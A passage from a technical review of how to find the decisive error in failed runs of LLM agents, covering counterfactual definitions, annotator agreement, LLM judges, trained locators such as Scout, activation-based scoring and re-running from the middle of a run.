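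6. It opens a teapot that holds 0.6 litres, although the same list shows a suitable one that holds 1.2.
7. It reads the description, which repeats the figure of 0.6 litres.
8. It selects the colour blue.
9. It reads the reviews.
10. It buys the teapot, which ends the run in failure.

The first mistake is step 3, where the agent slipped with the filter, which it later repaired. The earliest unrecovered error is step 6, where it chose the wrong teapot, because it never reconsidered that choice. The point of no return is step 10, when it paid, since it could have left the product page at any time before then. If the shop ends every attempt after ten steps, that point moves to step 7, because the agent needs four steps to go back, open the right teapot, select blue and buy it.

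The decisive error could be step 3 or step 6. The answer depends on who finishes the run after the correction.

### Who finishes the run

Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error with a counterfactual. Take a failed run $\tau$ with a mistake at step $t$. Replace the action $a_t$ with a correct one, $\tilde a_t$, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the run continue to a new ending. Call the result $\tau^{(t)}$. With $y = 1$ for success, as before,

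$$\Delta_t(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y(\tau) = 0 \text{ and } y(\tau^{(t)}) = 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad t^* = \min\{t : \Delta_t(\tau) = 1\}.$$

The formula does not specify how the run continues after the correction, but Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this means the agent makes no further mistakes. Correcting step 3 of the teapot run would then be enough, because the agent would go on to choose the larger teapot. Step 3 is the earliest step whose correction leads to success, so it counts as the decisive error, even though the agent had already repaired it. In general, if the task is still solvable when the agent makes its first mistake, this reading makes that mistake the decisive error.

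Researchers who use the definition usually don't intend this. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same counterfactual, but its guidelines tell annotators to skip mistakes that the agent later corrected. *DeFA* (2026) has a judge check whether a correct alternative was feasible at the step. When several steps qualify, the judge compares how directly each one explains the failure, so it doesn't automatically choose the earliest. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) also tells its judge to consider later self-correction, and to break ties in favour of the first point that blocked recovery.

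Suppose instead that the agent itself finishes the run, and that it succeeds 30% of the time from the correctly filtered list, 90% after opening the right teapot, and 5% after opening the small one. If it also repairs a wrong filter 90% of the time, correcting step 3 raises its chance of success from 27% to 30%, while correcting step 6 raises it from 5% to 90%. Step 6 is now clearly the decisive error. A single rerun could still be misleading, because 30% of runs corrected at step 3 would succeed even though the correction barely helps.

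The original formula also lacks a control. It compares the corrected run with the recorded failure, but two things differ between them: the action at step $t$ and the competence of whoever acts afterwards. A flawless shopper who took over just after the slip at step 3 would have reset the filter and succeeded anyway, so the correction deserves no credit. A fairer comparison gives both actions the same continuation:

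$$G_t^{\mu,B} = Q^{\mu,B}(h_t, \tilde a_t) - Q^{\mu,B}(h_t, a_t).$$

Here $Q^{\mu,B}$ is the probability of success if policy $\mu$ takes over after the given action and the whole run may last at most $B$ steps. With the agent itself as $\mu$, the gain is 3 percentage points at step 3 and 85 at step 6. With a flawless $\mu$ and no step limit, the gain is 100 points at step 10 and zero elsewhere. Limiting the run to ten steps moves the 100-point gain to step 7. So the same formula can select either the agent's worst choice or the step after which success is no longer possible, depending on $\mu$ and $B$.

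| Definition | Step in the teapot run |
|---|---|
| First mistake | 3 |
| Decisive error, flawless continuation, no control | 3 |
| Decisive error, the agent continues | 6 |
| Earliest unrecovered error | 6 |
| Point of no return, ten-step limit | 7 |
| Point of no return, no limit | 10 |

Some scoring methods decide which step counts as the error by assumption. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each action by its advantage under an optimal policy, estimated from how far reinforcement learning has shifted the action's probability. This avoids reruns, which are often impossible for agents because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. But a policy much better than the agent being trained can recover from errors that would defeat that agent, so the method may score those errors as minor.

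A repaired error can also matter if it uses up too much of the budget. If the agent in the example had spent forty steps on the wrong filter and then run out of time, the repair would have come too late. Qi and colleagues therefore keep a repaired error as a candidate if the repair took more than half of the run.

### What annotated failures look like

Real failed runs contain many more errors than the invented run. In a pilot study, Qi and colleagues took 50 failed runs from two existing datasets, each with one critical step already marked, and had three annotators look for every other error. They counted a step as an error only if all three annotators marked it independently and cited evidence. Even so, the 50 runs contained 381 errors in 1,373 steps, or about 7.6 per run.

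Of the 331 errors other than the critical ones, the agent later repaired 61.9%. Another 31.4% persisted to the end, and 6.6% were dormant, meaning they were never corrected but nothing later depended on them. In one dormant case, the agent counted four search results as two but never used the number. Repaired errors outnumbered critical ones by about four to one, and the average run had two persistent errors besides the critical one. These shares are rough because the annotators often disagreed about whether an error was repaired, persistent or dormant.

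A customer-service run from the same paper illustrates these types. A customer wanted to change two flights and, within a $200 budget, possibly upgrade to business class. At step 9, the agent searched for flights without considering the customer's preferred hours, but still found a suitable one. At step 13, it omitted a $30 insurance fee, which affected several later estimates. At step 25, it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline required the same cabin on every flight in a reservation. The booking system then charged for business class both ways, the payment failed, and the agent tried one payment method after another before transferring the customer to a human. The human annotators chose step 25 as the decisive error. Correcting the insurance fee would not have prevented the impossible offer, and the payment errors arose only because of that offer.

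Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering, where a failing test or an error message often exposes the problem, and 19% in computer use, where feedback is poorer. Within each of these two domains, agents that acknowledged the mistake recovered about as often as agents that did not.

Errors also cluster. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A step was therefore 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Part of this is surely one error leading to another, as with the failed payments above, but the ratio overstates that effect because some tasks, and some stretches of a task, are too hard for the agent and produce several wrong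 steps in a row.

Because errors cluster in this way, the definition chosen matters for training. Many of the later errors are responses to a bad situation that the agent would not have reached if it had acted well earlier. Correcting the start of the cluster may remove all of them, whereas correcting a step near the end teaches the agent how to act in a situation it should have avoided.

### How far annotators agree

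Agreement between annotators limits how precisely anyone can locate an error. The usual measure is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Qi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.91 for the critical step on 400 runs from τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and 0.67 on 86 coding runs from SWE-Bench Pro. Rahman and colleagues report 0.73 for the first mistake. A poor decision in a long coding run is harder to trace to one step than an error in the customer-service tasks, which is often a plain breach of a written policy.

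The coding figure overstates how often the annotators agreed. Qi and colleagues started with 110 coding runs and dropped 24 on which no two of the three annotators chose the same step. On the remaining 86, pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on average, but including the dropped runs lowers this to about 52%. The annotators had also seen suggestions from three language models, which may have made their answers more alike. They judged from reading alone, without rerunning the agent, whether correcting a step would have changed the outcome. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators first worked independently, and their agreement on the step was 0.64 by Krippendorff's alpha.

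Many of the labels in Who&When are uncertain, though the dataset is widely used. The three experts who labeled it were unsure of 15% to 30% of their annotations before discussing them. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of the runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In seven of those 14, they found no clear error at the marked step.

Part of the difficulty comes from the definition. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the fault in 88 Who&When runs back to its origin. In 40 runs the origin was the step that human experts had marked, in 37 it was an earlier step, and in 11 it was a later one. When it was earlier, a plan or a list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the marked step merely acted on it. When it was later, the agents had usually repaired the marked error and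 then failed because of another. In one such case, described by Barke and colleagues, the agents recovered from the marked failure by switching from the web-browsing agent to the file-reading agent, but did not recover after an agent later invented a file path.

Experts can also disagree about what the agent should have done. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs, and their answers differed in up to about 60% of cases. An expert who expects the agent to search the web first will fault an early decision to write code, while another will accept it. The paper concludes that a failure often has several reasonable explanations, and that a benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark some of them wrong.

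This ambiguity is less serious for training than for assigning blame. A preference pair can use any step at which a clearly better action was available, even if that step wasn't the one true cause of the failure, and a run may have several such steps. Labeling a harmless or correct step as the error is a greater danger.

### Failures with no single decisive step

Some failed runs have no single decisive mistake. Rahman and colleagues could not identify one in 588 runs, 43% of those that failed. The share was 50% in software engineering, 43% in computer use and 28% in science. They attribute these failures to problems that build up over several weak decisions. Some of the software runs may also have produced correct solutions that faulty tests rejected, since such tests are common in SWE-bench Verified.

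One reason a failed run may have no single decisive error is that it contains several independent faults. Suppose a research agent misreads a date at step 4 and uses the wrong currency at step 15, and either error alone would spoil the answer. Correcting step 15 leaves the wrong date in the history, while correcting step 4 helps only if the agent then gets the currency right. If it reliably repeats the currency error, no single correction turns the failure into success. Among the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, 34 had a second, causally independent fault whose effects also reached the outcome.

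An agent may also abandon one plan and try another, making a different decisive error in each attempt. Repairing any one of these errors might have saved the run. Ma and colleagues found such separate attempts in 9 of their 14 uncertain cases. A rule that always picks the earliest error discards the others, although each could supply a useful preference pair.

Slow drift is harder to handle. The agent takes many defensible steps that together lead away from the task, or it repeats an action that was reasonable the first time. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) handles repetition by labelling a set of steps as errors. The first unsuccessful query counts as legitimate exploration, and every equivalent query made after the same unhelpful result counts as an error. This labelling suits training because it penalises the failure to adapt and not the original attempt.

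In other runs the task or the environment is at fault. Barke and colleagues sorted the critical failures in 170 runs into nine categories. Four of these are missing information from the user, requests for which the agent had no tool, blocks by safety or access rules, and system failures. These four cover about a quarter of the runs, and 41% of those from one retail benchmark. The agent can share the blame, for instance if it should have asked the user a question, but no action it chooses can supply a missing tool or repair a failed connection.

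Such faults can be hard to see in the labels. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by one hand-built team of agents had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a call from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. Those agents may well have made mistakes earlier, but correcting them would not necessarily have prevented the crash. Developers should remove such runs before looking for errors, and can find them by searching the logs for the provider's error message.

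### Matching the definition to the training method

A model that scores steps as they happen should be trained on first mistakes, because that label depends only on the history and the action, which are both in the model's input. A label for an unrecovered error also depends on what the agent did afterwards, so the same action in the same situation could count as an error in one run and not in another. Masking can also use every step that was wrong when the agent took it, including those it later repaired, because the repair stays in the training data.

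The earliest unrecovered error suits methods that treat the steps before the error differently from the steps after it. In *Distill Until Divergence*, Huang and Zhu (2026) use this error as the boundary where extra guidance should stop in a failed run. If a failed run has no valid boundary, their method does not assign one. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 80.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 72.8% when they chose the boundary at random. The boundary's location therefore matters, even when a language model estimates it.

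The point of no return is most useful for finding actions that need a check beforehand, such as payments and deletions. It is a weaker guide to what the agent should learn. In the teapot run, a preference pair at step 10 would teach the agent to leave a product page just before paying, even though its mistake was opening the wrong product.

For step-level preference pairs, it is best to define the decisive error using the agent's own continuations. After training, the agent must finish the task from wherever its new action leads, so the gain $G_t$ should reflect its own abilities. A stronger model's continuation can show that a situation is still recoverable, but the agent might not be able to recover from it.

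By this measure, a repaired slip is a poor rejected example. Correcting the filter in the teapot run gains 3 percentage points and correcting the choice of teapot gains 85, yet DPO gives both pairs the same weight at the start of training. A dataset built from first mistakes could devote much of its training signal to errors the agent already handles, especially in software engineering, where most runs with a first mistake still succeed. Some of these slips are also useful exploration, such as a failed command that reveals which version of a library is installed, and training against them can make the agent less likely to test its assumptions. A repaired error belongs in a preference pair only if the repair took enough time or steps to endanger the task, or if the error did damage the repair could not undo.

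## Finding the error by reading the run

Having a language model judge read a failed run and pick the step with the error takes fewer resources than any other way of finding it. The judge needs no access to the environment, so this works even when the developer can't restart the task from the middle. However, the judge can only estimate from the text whether a different action would have made the run succeed. In most published tests, judges pick the wrong step more often than the right one, although the result depends heavily on the prompt and on what else the judge is given.

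### How to ask the judge

Zhang and colleagues tried three basic prompts when they introduced Who&When. With the whole-run prompt, the judge reads the full record and gives one step number. With the step-by-step prompt, the judge reads the run up to its first step, then up to its second, and so on, stopping when it decides that the latest step contains the decisive error. With the halving prompt, the judge decides which half of the run contains the error, then does the same with that half, and so on until one step is left.

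For a run of $T$ steps, the whole-run prompt processes each step once. Halving processes fewer than $2T$ steps in total, because each round covers half as much as the one before. Going step by step can process $T(T+1)/2$ steps in total, or 7,260 for a run of 120 steps, unless the server can reuse its work on earlier steps.

Small mistakes by the judge add up with both multi-call prompts. If a step-by-step judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has a 42% chance of reaching an error at step 18 without a false alarm. Searching a 120-step run by repeated halving takes about seven choices in a row, and a judge that gets each one right 90% of the time gets all seven right 48% of the time.

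Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, compared the three prompts on the two parts of Who&When, one with short runs of at most 10 steps and the other with long runs that average 52. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the judge, without seeing the correct answer to the task, named the exact step that the human experts had marked.

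| Prompt | GPT-4o, short runs | GPT-4o, long runs | GPT-5, short runs | GPT-5, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 14.8 | 6.9 | 18.5 | 4.6 |
| Step by step | 20.6 | 13.8 | 24.3 | 18.4 |
| Halving | 22.2 | 4.6 | 41.8 | 21.8 |
| Random guess | 12.1 | 5.1 | 12.1 | 5.1 |

On the long runs, both models did about as well as chance with the whole-run prompt. Halving was no better than chance with GPT-4o but was the best prompt with GPT-5, which would be expected if a small improvement in each choice multiplies over several rounds. The test sets had only 63 short and 29 long runs, so one long run changes the score by 3.4 points and small differences mean little.

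Whole-run prompts can do much better than this. Qi and colleagues used one with seven newer models on the same short runs, and the models found the marked step 29% to 47% of the time. The models and the prompt wording both changed, so it isn't clear which raised the accuracy. Accuracy figures from different papers are not comparable, even on the same dataset.

AgentDebug (2025) gives the judge a taxonomy of errors, organised by the phase of the agent's work in which they occur, and asks for a structured diagnosis. Qi and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-235B, an open model, as the judge. It did better than a plain whole-run prompt to the same model on all three datasets that AgentDebug's developers had built, and worse on all four others. On customer-service runs it scored 26.0%, compared with 42.8% for the plain prompt. A list of error types seems to help when it matches the tasks and to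 distract the judge otherwise.

AgentRx, the system from Barke and colleagues, first flags steps that break an explicit rule, such as a company policy or the required format of a tool call, and then has a judge choose among them. In the same comparison, AgentRx beat the plain prompt on the long Who&When runs (25.9% against 17.2%) but had a slightly lower average. The quality of its rules limits how well it can work, and many wrong decisions don't break any rule.

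### What else to show the judge

A judge without the correct answer has to solve part of the task to find where the agent went wrong. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues repeated their comparison with the correct answer in the prompt. GPT-5's accuracy with halving rose from 41.8% to 47.1% on short runs and from 21.8% to 24.1% on long ones. The gain was larger on a separate collection of 2,226 mostly short runs, where GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy rose from 44.5% to 59.3%. With the whole-run prompt, however, including the answer sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy.

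Details of the failure may help more than the answer. When Qi and colleagues built their benchmark, they first had three models suggest the step with the decisive error in each run. They gave the models the full run, the correct specification of the task, and the evaluation's report of what had failed, which for coding runs meant the failing tests. On the coding runs, GPT-5.4's suggestions matched the final human label 55.8% of the time, up from 10.5% in the main experiment, which withheld these details. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 48.8% of the time, up from 17.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 31.4%, also up from 17.4%.

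These gains are partly artificial, because the annotators saw the suggestions before choosing their labels and the main experiment shortened the runs. Still, the fivefold difference for GPT-5.4 is hard to explain by those two factors alone. Benchmarks withhold the failure details because an agent in real use has no answer key. A developer who trains on failed runs usually has one, since an outcome check marked the runs as failures. The developer should therefore give the judge the failing tests or the reference answer, and can expect better accuracy than most published figures.

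The extra information can cause hindsight bias. A judge given the name of the file that needed the fix may fault the agent for opening another file first, even if that was the sensible place to look. The prompt should instruct the judge to count a step as an error only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time.

### How accuracy falls on long runs

In the main experiment by Qi and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the directly prompted models, averaging 31.3% over seven datasets. It scored 52.5% on customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 17.4% on SWE-Bench Pro coding runs, which averaged 120 steps. Part of this drop comes from how the researchers shortened the input. They cut each step to 2,048 characters and each run to 16,384 tokens, which leaves about 137 tokens per step in a 120-step run. A judge with a larger context could have read more of the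 evidence.

Rahman and colleagues tested six frontier models on TRAVERSE, the benchmark they built from their labelled runs. They gave each model the whole run and a definition of an error, and asked it to name the step with the earliest error, or to answer −1 if every step was sound. The table covers only runs that contained an error, and shows how often each model named the exact step and how often it came within three steps.

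| Judge | Software, exact (%) | Software, within 3 (%) | Computer use, exact (%) | Computer use, within 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 45.8 | 29.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 32.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1 | 32.4 | 22.7 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 | 31.5 | 27.7 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 54.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 24.6 | 41.9 |

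Claude Opus 4.6 scored so low on software runs mainly because it usually answered that nothing was wrong, flagging an error in only 31.7% of the runs that had one. When it did flag one, it named the right step about 23% of the time, close to GPT-5.5's 27%. GPT-5.5 had the opposite bias. It flagged 82% of the runs that had an error, but two in five of the software runs it flagged had none. A developer who already knows that a run failed can reduce this bias by telling the judge.

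These scores measure a harder task than the one a developer faces. The judges were not given the run's outcome, failing tests or a reference answer, and they had to find the first mistake, which the agent usually repaired in software runs. Stronger models have also come out since both studies, and the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with the halving prompt suggests that newer judges could do considerably better.

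### TrajDebug's three stages

A judge that reads a long run in one go has to notice the errors, work out which ones mattered and choose among them in a single answer. Qi and colleagues' system, TrajDebug, does these jobs separately. A model first writes three versions of every step, limited to 3,000, 1,200 and 600 characters. Later prompts include the detailed versions of the steps under examination and the short versions of distant ones.

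In the first stage, the judge goes through the run step by step and looks for conflicts, seeing only the current step and the earlier history. To report an error, it must quote word for word both the wrong statement or action in the current step and the text that this contradicts, which can come from the task, from earlier in the run or from the same step. This rule excludes vague complaints that the agent seems off track, but it also makes some real errors hard to report, such as a poor strategy that contradicts nothing in writing.

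The second stage groups reports about the same violated rule or fact into one error. The judge then checks whether a later step explicitly returned to the error and corrected it, and whether the error affected the ending. An error counts as affecting the ending if it caused an irreversible change, left a wrong belief that shaped the final result, or took more than half of the run to repair. Only errors that affected the ending become candidates.

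In the third stage, the judge sees the candidates with their evidence and picks the one that best explains the failure. For the airline run described earlier, the first stage reported 15 conflicts. The second stage grouped them into nine errors and kept four: the missing insurance fee at step 13, the impossible upgrade offer at step 25, and two payment errors at steps 33 and 39. In the third stage, the judge chose step 25, as the human annotators had.

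With Qwen3-235B as the judge, TrajDebug averaged 34.1% accuracy over the seven datasets, compared with 25.7% for the same model prompted directly. On the SWE-Bench Pro runs it scored 24.4%, compared with 17.4%. Compressing distant steps mattered most. On the customer-service and coding sets, replacing the compression with plain truncation cut average accuracy from 38.6% to 17.6%, while removing the quotation requirement lowered it by 5 points and removing the second stage lowered it by 7.

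TrajDebug uses about 1.4 million tokens per run, 40 times as many as a direct prompt. For 5,000 failed runs, that is 6.9 billion tokens instead of about 170 million. To see whether the extra computation alone explained the gain, Qi and colleagues prompted the same model directly 40 times per run and took the most common answer, which scored 29.6%. The three-stage structure therefore added about 4.5 points for a similar number of tokens. TrajDebug beat a single direct call to Gemini 3.1 Pro by less than 3 points, so a stronger judge with a plain prompt may be the better choice.

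The middle filter also discards many correct answers. In 58% of the 869 runs, the candidates that reached the third stage did not include the step that human annotators had marked. TrajDebug recovers some of these because the final judge may name a step outside the list if it can supply the missing evidence, and 197 of its 363 correct answers came that way. A similar pipeline should pass the candidates on as suggestions that the final judge can overrule.

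### Training a model to find the error

A developer with enough labelled runs can train a small model to find errors. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, which has 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 coding and computer-use runs with every step labelled as correct or incorrect. The labels contain no reasoning, so the team gave Gemini 3 Flash each run with its labels and had it write an analysis of every step. They regenerated any analysis whose verdicts differed from the labels. Scout first learned to reproduce these analyses through supervised fine-tuning.

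In a second stage, Scout wrote four analyses of each run, and reinforcement learning favoured those that scored above the average of the four. The choice of reward is instructive because about 91% of the steps in the data are correct. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that the analysis leaves alone and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it catches. If the reward were the average of the two, a model could earn 0.5 on every flawed run by calling all the steps correct. Rahman and colleagues multiplied them instead:

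$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,\mathbb{1}[\hat g = g], \qquad R_{\text{step}} = R_c \cdot R_i \ \text{ for a run with a mistake.}$$

For a run without mistakes, $R_{\text{step}}$ is 1 if the analysis marks every step as correct and 0 otherwise. The last term gives 0.3 if the verdict $\hat g$ on whether the run contains a mistake is right. For a flawed run, marking every step as correct now earns nothing, while marking every step as wrong earns 0.3, so the model has a reward to learn from before it can locate mistakes.

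Rahman and colleagues report that Scout finds first mistakes more accurately than much larger frontier judges on 258 runs kept out of its training. Using Scout to pick the best of an agent's several attempts at a task also raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro instead gave 84.3% and 75.8%. Scout's training runs came from versions of these two benchmarks, so the fairer test of transfer is BixBench, a set of biology data analyses not used in its training. Success there rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. Choosing a good run is also easier than finding the bad step in a failed one.

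Other trained locators learn from failed runs in which only the decisive step is labelled. AgenTracer (2025) is an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on about 2,500 such runs, and Oh and colleagues use it as the specialist baseline on Who&When. Since human labels are expensive, some developers create failed runs in which the position of the error is already known. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 runs of this kind. Its creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed.

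However, inserted errors may not resemble the ones that agents make on their own. StepFinder (2026) is a classifier trained on artificially corrupted runs. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested it on Who&When, it found the marked step in 15.9% of short runs and 13.3% of long ones, not far above chance on the short runs. They had replaced the part of StepFinder that turns text into numbers, which may have lowered its accuracy. The result is still a good reason to check a trained locator before using it on a new kind of agent.

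### Reading the signal from inside a model

Two recent methods find the error using numbers that a model computes while processing the run. They need no training labels and don't involve asking a model where the error is.

SOAP, from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (October 2026), passes each step and its history through an open model and averages the model's internal activations over the step's tokens. This gives one vector per step, $v_t$. The method collects such vectors from a few dozen failed runs and computes their main directions with a singular value decomposition. Since most steps even in failed runs are ordinary, these directions mostly describe ordinary behaviour. A step gets a high error score $S_t$ if its vector has only small components along a chosen group of the directions:

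$$S_t = \frac{1}{q(v_t) + \epsilon},$$

where $q$ is the average squared component and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The highest score often falls on a consequence of the error, such as an error message or a failed retry, instead of the error itself. SOAP corrects for this with the model's attention weights, which indicate how much each later step draws on each earlier one. The final score is $\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma B_i$, where $B_i$ averages the scores of the later steps, weighted by how strongly they attend to step $i$, and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In one run, an agent submitted code that looped over an empty search result. The uncorrected score peaked at the crash report, and the correction moved the peak one step back, to the faulty code.

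With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the marked step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs and 34.5% of the long ones, in under a second per run. The best prompting method with the same model scored 39.7% and 21.8%. The attention correction added 8.5 points on short runs but only about 1 on long ones.

SOAP still needs some labelled runs to choose the group of directions, the model layer and the strength of the correction. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a fifth of each dataset for this. Much of the method's accuracy seems to come from choosing these settings. When the researchers replaced the learned directions with random ones and tuned the settings again, accuracy on short runs was still 33.3%, compared with 12.1% for random guessing. The method transfers moderately well to runs from another team of agents. With a different model of 8 billion parameters, directions learned from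 the long Who&When runs gave 39.7% accuracy on the short ones, compared with 45.5% for directions learned from the short runs themselves. But the researchers again used labels from the short runs to choose the settings.

The second method is the scoring rule of Oh and colleagues mentioned earlier, which they call the progress advantage. It compares an action's probability after reinforcement learning with its probability before:

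$$\hat A(h_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

This is the same log-ratio that DPO uses as an implicit reward. If reinforcement learning has found the best policy for its objective, the ratio equals the advantage of the action under that policy, even when the environment responds at random. The method combines the token values in each step into one score and picks the step with the lowest score as the error. It came close to AgenTracer on the long runs in Who&When, with no training for the task.

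The method needs the weights of both models. A developer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning has them, but developers seldom release the exact version from which that training started. Oh and colleagues tested a substitute for the starting model in a puzzle game, where they trained the model themselves and used the signal to choose one attempt out of 128. The method chose a successful attempt for each of 64 puzzles with the true starting model, but beat random choice by only 4.1 points with an earlier base model. The best way to combine token values also varied between tasks, so this method too needs a few labelled runs for tuning.

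### Near misses and short runs

The scores so far count only exact matches with the marked step, which can understate a judge's usefulness. TrajDebug's average rises from 34.1% to 50.2% if answers up to three steps before the marked step count as correct, and to 72.8% if answers within five steps on either side do. Some disagreements are also reasonable, since human annotators often choose different steps in long coding runs.

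The value of a near miss depends on whether the judge names a step too early or too late, and on how the developer uses that step. If the step is slightly too early, restarting the run there still gives the agent a chance to avoid the error, but a preference pair built there would mark a sound action as rejected. If the step is slightly too late, the agent has already made the error, and the named action may well be a second mistake because errors cluster. A pair built there can still teach the agent to recover from the first error.

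One experiment suggests that locating the error exactly matters less than one would expect from the scores. Qi and colleagues had a model write a hint about the step a judge had named, gave the hint to the agent, and let it retry the tasks it had failed. Hints based on a plain prompt's answers raised overall success by 6 to 8 points on three sets of tasks, and hints based on TrajDebug's answers raised it by 8 to 10. The difference was six tasks out of 264. Because the agent retried only failed tasks, a second attempt without a hint would also have produced some of each gain.

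Short runs, by contrast, make a judge look better than it is. The best exact score in TRAVERSE, 63.2%, comes from science runs that average 12 steps, and half of those runs have their first mistake within the first few steps. Allowing near misses inflates scores on short runs further, because a margin of three steps on either side covers up to seven steps and the short Who&When runs have at most ten. SOAP's three highest-ranked steps include the marked one in 74.6% of those short runs, but three random steps would include it in about 36%. On the long runs, SOAP's top three include it 42.5% of the time, a stronger result relative to chance, which would give only about 15%.

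### Auditing a judge before using it

A judge's accuracy varies so much with the task, run length and prompt that a developer should test it on the agent's own failures before using it to label thousands of them. Fifty to a hundred runs are enough to detect a bad judge. The developer should first remove crashes and other runs in which the agent was not at fault, then sample the remaining failures at random, making sure long runs are well represented.

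Two people should then agree on one definition of the error, label each run independently without seeing the judge's answer, and discuss the runs on which they differ. It helps to have them record every step where the agent did something clearly worse than an available alternative, as well as the step they consider decisive, and to let them answer that no single step caused the failure.

For building preference pairs, the most useful figure is the share of the judge's named steps where the action was a real mistake and a better alternative existed. Suppose a judge names a step in 80 of 100 runs and declines to answer in the rest. If it names the decisive step in only 30 runs but a real, correctable mistake in 56, its exact-match score is 30% of all runs, while 70% of the steps it names are usable. The developer should also note whether the wrong answers fall early or late, and whether accuracy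 drops in the longest runs.

The judge also has to beat trivial rules. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that always naming the longest step as the error was right in 19% to 20% of both the short and the long Who&When runs, which is better than GPT-5 did on either set with the whole-run prompt. Other simple rules to try are picking a random step and picking the position where errors most often occur.

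A sample of this size gives only a rough estimate. The 95% margin of error for a share $p$ measured on $n$ runs is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a judge that is right 30% of the time, this is 13 points with 50 runs and 9 points with 100. The audit can therefore tell a judge with 30% accuracy from one with 60%, but not from one with 35%. If the developer tries many prompts on the same runs and keeps the best, that prompt's score will be too high by chance. Choosing the prompt on about a third of the runs and measuring it on the rest is safer.

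If too few of the answers are usable, the developer can ask two different judges and keep only the runs on which they agree. This discards some runs, but failed runs are usually plentiful. The audit should then measure the remaining answers separately, because two language models can share weaknesses and agree on the wrong step.

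## Finding the error by re-running from the middle

A developer who can restart a task partway through can measure a step's effect instead of relying on a judge's reading. The developer restores the situation just before the suspected step, lets the agent finish the task several times, and counts the successes. The developer then does the same from just after the step. If the agent often succeeds when started before the step but seldom when started after it, the step made failure much more likely.

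### Measuring the chance of success

Researchers call each of these completions a rollout. With $N$ rollouts from history $h_t$, the estimated chance of success is

$$\hat V(h_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the outcome check's result for rollout $i$. This is a Monte Carlo estimate: a frequency in random samples stands in for a probability that nobody can calculate. If the environment always responds to an action in the same way, the action's advantage is the change in the chance of success:

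$$A(h_t, a_t) = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t).$$

A sharp drop between neighbouring points therefore marks the decisive error, defined by the agent's own continuations.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) applies this measurement to 60 failed coding runs. In one of them, an attempt to fix a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, 9 of 32 rollouts started just before step 6 succeeded, but none of the 32 started just after it did. Step 6 was only a file search, but it turned the agent towards the wrong part of the code. Across the 60 runs, the decisive step came a median of 27% of the way through, and the point of no return came a median of 19 steps later, so for much of a typical run the agent could still have succeeded but probably wouldn't.

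In a close reading of four of these runs, the decisive step was usually the one where the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis, and it often looked harmless. Older judges mistakenly picked the action that followed, such as the faulty fix or the failing test. GPT-6 judges came closer, picking the step where the agent stated the diagnosis in full, but they also reported an error in 8 of 10 successful runs that had no drop.

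In some runs, the measured chance of success falls gradually over many steps, with no sharp drop. This fits the slow drift that human annotators struggled to label. Re-running at least shows that such a run has no single decisive step, whereas a judge asked to find one will usually name one.

### Scoring actions along an expert's run

The best-known use of this idea for training agents is IPR, short for iterative step-level process refinement, from Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*. IPR compares two actions taken from the same point, one by an expert and one by the agent:

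1. Fine-tune a model on expert runs and keep a frozen copy as the scorer.
2. Follow an expert's run for its first $t-1$ steps. Then let the agent choose step $t$ and finish the task.
3. From the expert's action, have the scorer finish the task five times, sampling at temperature 1 so that the attempts vary. Do the same from the agent's action.
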